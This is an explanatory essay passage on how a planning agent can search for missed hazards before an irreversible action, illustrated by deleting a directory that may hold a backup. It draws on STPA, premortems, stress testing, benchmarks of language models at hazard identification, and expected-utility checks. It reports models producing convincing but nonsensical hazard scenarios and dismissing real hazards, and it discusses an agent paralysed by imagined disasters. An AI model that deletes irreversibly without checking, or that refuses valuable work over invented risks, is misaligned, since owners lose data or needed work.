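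The evidence for STPA is encouraging but comes largely from its supporters. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Kim's *STPA to Subsea* describes a US missile defense system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. That is strong evidence that the earlier analysis was incomplete, but STPA can be incomplete too. According to a mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a second method found problems that one STPA analysis had missed, and a third found still more.

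### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly. Each member separately writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. For the cleanup, the prompt might be "It is tomorrow, and deleting the directory turned out to be a disaster. What happened?" Unlike a fault tree, a premortem doesn't require anyone to name the harm first.

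A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington measured how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind, but it couldn't test whether the reasons were correct. It also indicated that being certain of the event mattered more than placing it in the past. Klein overstated this evidence in citing it to claim that imagining an event as having already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons for it by 30%. A premortem still takes little effort and can add possibilities to a list, but the team then has to judge their probabilities separately, because the exercise begins by assuming that the failure happened.

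### Letting a program look for failures

In *adaptive stress testing*, a second program searches for failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The second program controls the chance events in a simulator, such as the movements of other aircraft, and learns which sequences lead to a failure. At each step it receives a score of ln p, where p is the probability of the event it chose. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a penalty, which increases with how far the run stayed from failing. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring run that fails is the most likely route to failure that the program has found.

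Suppose a collision requires three unlucky events, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs on average to produce one collision. If each event brings the aircraft noticeably closer together, the search can find the events one at a time, perhaps in a few hundred runs. The driving planner by Danesh and colleagues relies on a similar adversary.

Like splitting, this search has little information to use in the case of the broad delete command. But a tester could run the command on a full copy of the server and count the run as a failure if any program stops working or any data becomes unrecoverable. The copy would contain links and backups that nobody had listed, so this test could reveal an outcome nobody had thought of. It would still miss effects outside the copy, such as a colleague needing one of the files next month.

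### How many hazards language models miss

A language model can list hazards in seconds, and several studies have compared such lists with experts' work. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave 19 models questions about laboratory safety, including 404 realistic scenarios. The highest-scoring model averaged 67.85% at identifying hazards, so it missed roughly a third of what the reference answers contained. Models averaged 70.31% on the most common hazards but 52.91% on mistakes in handling equipment or materials.

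GPT-4o-mini, a small model that wrote long lists, scored highest. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, larger models from the same family scored higher than it did. Going from three hazards to five improved scores more than going from five to ten, so asking for a longer list helps, but with diminishing returns. These models are now far out of date, so their percentages are a poor guide to how current models would score.

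A list of possible outcomes can also look convincing when much of it is wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on HAZOP, a standard method for finding hazards in chemical plants, in which a team considers how each flow, pressure or temperature could depart from its intended value. All four produced worksheets that closely resembled an expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them made sense.

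*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It contains 3,000 cases from the car industry, all involving a vehicle that accelerates or applies drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe what could happen and then rate the risk. They were very good at naming the people in danger, with scores up to the maximum of 1, but no model scored above 0.2 on reproducing the experts' chain of events.

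The models often left out circumstances such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the experts described a car accelerating downhill toward another vehicle 33 meters ahead, while a model's description had the car accelerating on a straight road and hitting the vehicle in front. The published summary gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may not have been given the slope. Leaving it out merges a steep road and a flat one into the same scenario, even though the driver's chance of stopping differs.

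Wu and colleagues also found that asking models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to decide wrongly that a case needed no special safety measures. Without written reasoning, they made this error in 14.9% of the cases that did need such measures, compared with 41.0% with it. For the most serious class in the data, the error rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A model can therefore list a hazard and then dismiss it, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily help.

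Adding structure to the search may improve it further. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a process in which engineers review a model's work at fixed points and the model can look up safety documents. In a small manufacturing example, this process produced a better list of hazards than a plain request, but the list was still less complete than the one experts made on their own.

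### Keeping the lists separate

The order in which people and models work can matter as much as their ability. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards will tend to think in its categories, spend time checking its entries instead of looking for gaps, and doubt any hazard it left out. In a theoretical model, Siddique assumes, without measuring it, that checking takes up 60% to 70% of the engineer's effort.

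Suppose a model finds 60% of the hazards and an engineer working alone finds 70%. If they miss hazards independently, their combined list contains 88% of them (1 − 0.4×0.3). If the engineer reads the model's list first and then finds only 40% of what it missed, the total is 76% (0.6 + 0.4×0.4). The engineer should therefore make a list before seeing the model's, then ask the model what is missing.

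Having several models search for missing outcomes may add less than having several people do it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models that assessed cancer research tended to name the same limitations, while experts named different, complementary ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that when a language model played several experts, its estimates varied less than those of real experts. The paper notes that this could be genuine agreement or a lack of diversity.

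When everyone has the same limited information, they can also all miss the same outcomes. In *RECALL-MM* (2025), a language model predicted the hazards of consumer products from descriptions of their appearance. It scored 0.93 for choking but only 0.32 for poisoning, because toxic ingredients, unlike small parts, usually aren't visible. Similarly, ten models that see only the file names in a directory can't tell that "old_logs_2" is a backup. Giving one of them access to the company's backup records would be more useful than having all ten rely on the file names.

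### Estimating what a model has not yet said

A tester can estimate whether further questions to the same model would produce anything new. Suppose the tester asks it 200 times, in separate conversations, to name one possible result of the broad command. Some outcomes come up dozens of times, and 12 come up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next answer will be new at

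12 / 200 = 6%.

The reason is that if the tester sets aside one of the 200 answers at random, the chance that none of the other 199 names the same outcome is exactly 12 in 200. The next answer has nearly the same chance of naming a new outcome, since it comes from the same source and the tester compares it with 200 answers instead of 199. The 6% estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability that the model gives to answers it hasn't yet produced. With only 12 single mentions, the estimate could easily be off by 2 or 3 percentage points.

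The figure describes the model's answers, not the server. It is neither the chance of an unlisted disaster nor the share of possible outcomes that are missing. If the prompt calls the contents "old files" and the model would never mention a backup in response, the missing mass could fall to zero without the backup ever being listed. A model at temperature zero might give the same answer 200 times, which would produce no single mentions and an estimate of zero. The estimate also assumes independent answers, so ten items from one list don't count as ten answers, because a model avoids repeating itself within a list.

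Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one model lists 20 outcomes and another lists 18, 17 of which are also on the first list. The first model seems to have found about 94% of all outcomes, which implies a total of about 21, and the two lists together already contain 21. Now suppose an administrator lists 16 outcomes, only 8 of which are on the first model's list. By this comparison, the first model seems to have found only half of all outcomes, which implies a total of about 40. The second estimate is more believable because the two models probably miss some of the same outcomes.

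The same problem arose in a study of how people and models select papers for a literature review. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of selections containing 316 relevant papers. Seven of those papers appeared in only one set, and each time a person had selected them. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 papers that all four original methods had rejected. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but two might have belonged in the review. The study notes that a paper every method misses doesn't lower any method's measured success rate.

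### When another check is worth its cost

A planner can't search forever. Loui illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary phone call in which someone at an airport asks the decision theorist Howard Raiffa whether to rent an Alfa Romeo. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions, but the caller has no time to list them. Raiffa then asks for only the important ones, and the caller asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could answer by calculating the expected utility of leaving things out, or he could suggest that they start with whatever comes to mind and improve the model later.

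Loui prefers to start with a rough calculation and improve it. In his example, a caller is choosing between an Alfa and an economy car, and has a 0.4 chance of getting his department to pay for the car. Considering only the cost and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 0.4×10 − 0.6×1 = 3.4 and the economy car at 2. Then he remembers that the department's chairman will be annoyed, which lowers the Alfa's value by 2 if the department pays and by 3 if it doesn't. The Alfa is now worth 0.4×8 − 0.6×4 = 0.8, so he should take the economy car. Loui treats each calculation as an argument that a fuller one can defeat, and the caller acts on the best argument he has when time runs out.

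That works for a rental car, because little is lost by acting on an incomplete argument. For an irreversible action, a planner needs a better reason to stop than a deadline. It has to reason about how to reason, which is called *metareasoning*. Kathryn Laskey and Paul Lehner connected this with Savage's problem in *Metareasoning and the Problem of Small Worlds* (1994). A planner that works with simplified models also needs some way to judge whether the current one is good enough. This could lead to a regress, because that judgment also takes time, and the planner could then ask whether it was worth making. Loui's answer is to accept that the highest level of reasoning will be imperfect.

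A rule of thumb can serve at that level. Another check is worth making if

q × L > c,

where q is the chance that the check changes the choice, L is the average loss it then avoids, and c is its cost. Suppose an agent is about to run the broad command, and opening the directory first costs 0.1 units of delay. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the backup, which would save 50,008 units, the check is worth about 50 units. The agent should obviously look.

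The calculation is different for an agent that already suspects a backup and would otherwise delete carefully. It can gain at most 2 units by looking, the advantage of the broad command over careful deletion, so it should not look if doing so would use up more than that. Having a safe alternative that is nearly as good reduces the need for further searching.

A planner that evaluates one check at a time can also stop too early. Suppose each check reduces the plan's value by 0.5 units and has a 90% chance of finding an existing backup. After one clean result, the chance of a backup falls to about 1 in 10,000. The broad command is then worth about 5, so the planner would still choose careful deletion, which is worth 8. After a second, independent clean result, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 and the broad command is worth 9.5. Together, the two checks add about 1.5 units and use up 1, even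 though the first has no value on its own under the rule.

The hardest number to estimate is q, because the planner doesn't know what it has missed, but past records can help. If an extra review changed 2 of the last 400 decisions, q is about 0.005, and a review that costs 1 unit is worth making if the changed decisions avoid an average loss of more than 200 units each.

A decision-maker with limited memory can sometimes do best by ignoring certain possibilities altogether. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studies a decision-maker who has to guess which of N states is the true one but can remember only M different conditions. When N is small compared with M, the best policy behaves almost like ideal Bayesian reasoning. When N is large, it can be best never to guess some states, whatever the evidence, and to save memory for the others. The ignored states are typically unlikely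 or hard to detect, but if the evidence is noisy enough, ignoring some can be best even when all the states are equally likely.

Leung's decision-maker maximizes a long-run average in which each state counts in proportion to its probability and what is at stake. A loss of 50,000 could therefore justify remembering that what looks like an old log may be a backup, even though this state is unlikely and hard to detect, which seems to favor forgetting it. The model also excludes compromise actions that are not the best choice in any state but do fairly well in several, such as asking the owner before deleting anything. With such an option, an agent can protect itself from a state without identifying it.

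### When every option has an imagined disaster

A serious objection to this searching is that a language model asked "What else could go wrong?" will nearly always produce another answer. Suppose it suggests that careful deletion might set off a chain of failures that shuts down a hospital, with a utility of −10 billion and a probability of one in a billion. That lowers the value of careful deletion by 10, from 8 to −2, so doing nothing now looks better. But doing nothing could leave the disk full, which might also shut down a hospital. The agent's choice then depends on which disasters it happened to imagine, or it never acts.

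Dropping every improbable outcome would bring back the problems of de minimis thresholds. One alternative is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If no utility can fall below −100,000, the imagined hospital failure lowers the expected utility of careful deletion by only 0.0001 units, and the lost backup still counts in full. This *bounded utility* protects the agent from absurdly small probabilities, but not from overestimated ones. If the agent puts the chance of the hospital failure at 1 in 10,000, careful deletion again loses 10 units. The limit also assigns the same utility to all the worst disasters, so an agent that was certain to cause one of them would have no reason to keep it from getting worse.

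Another reply is to require the agent to explain, step by step, how the action would cause a danger before that danger can affect the choice. For the backup, this causal route is short. The directory may hold a backup, the company may have no other copy, and the command deletes everything in the directory. The agent can check the first two steps. A route to the hospital might need four failures. If each has a 1-in-10 chance given the ones before it, the route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is far higher than one in a billion, so writing out a route can make an invented danger look more serious. The requirement is useful only if the agent has evidence for the steps. Language models easily write plausible accounts, and most of the scenarios in the chemical plant worksheets made no sense.

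A strict version of this requirement would also exclude some real disasters. The French doctors in Panama could not have explained how bowls of water would spread yellow fever, because they didn't know that mosquitoes carried it. So it makes sense to require an explanation of how a disaster could happen before an agent gives up a valuable action, but not before it takes a precaution with little downside.

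Preferring reversible actions is the most useful of the three replies, because it can protect against dangers that nobody has named. Suppose the agent can move the files to cheaper storage and delete them after 30 days, which is worth 9 units if nothing goes wrong. If the backup is among them, there is a 99% chance that somebody notices in time and restores it at no extra cost. The expected utility is

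0.999×9 + 0.001×(0.99×9 − 0.01×50,000) ≈ 8.5.

The delay is better than careful deletion because it protects the backup even if the agent doesn't think of it. It would protect a colleague's unfinished work in the same way.

Chávez and Shachter measure this kind of flexibility by letting an uncertain probability range evenly from 0 to 1 and averaging how far an action falls short of the best action for each value. They call this average shortfall *brittleness*. If the uncertain probability is the chance of hitting the backup, the broad command has a brittleness of about 25,000 and careful deletion has almost none. Chávez and Shachter also show that the least brittle option does not always have the highest expected utility. Because an even spread gives the disaster an average probability of one half, applying the measure to the imagined hospital failure would paralyze the planner again. A planner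 should therefore use it only for dangers it has some reason to believe in.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on which outcomes are listed. Moving the files back doesn't undo the harm if they contained medical records and the cheaper storage was open to the public. Delay can be irreversible too, for example if the disk will be full in an hour and the server will then start losing orders. The earlier experiments with conservative agents showed that caution has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong.

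If no reversible action is available, the agent can at least tell the owner what it has and hasn't searched for. Taylor says in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that an analyst should know which types of hazard have not been investigated. A message such as "I checked the file names but not the links or the backup records" takes a few seconds to read, and the owner may know where the backup is.
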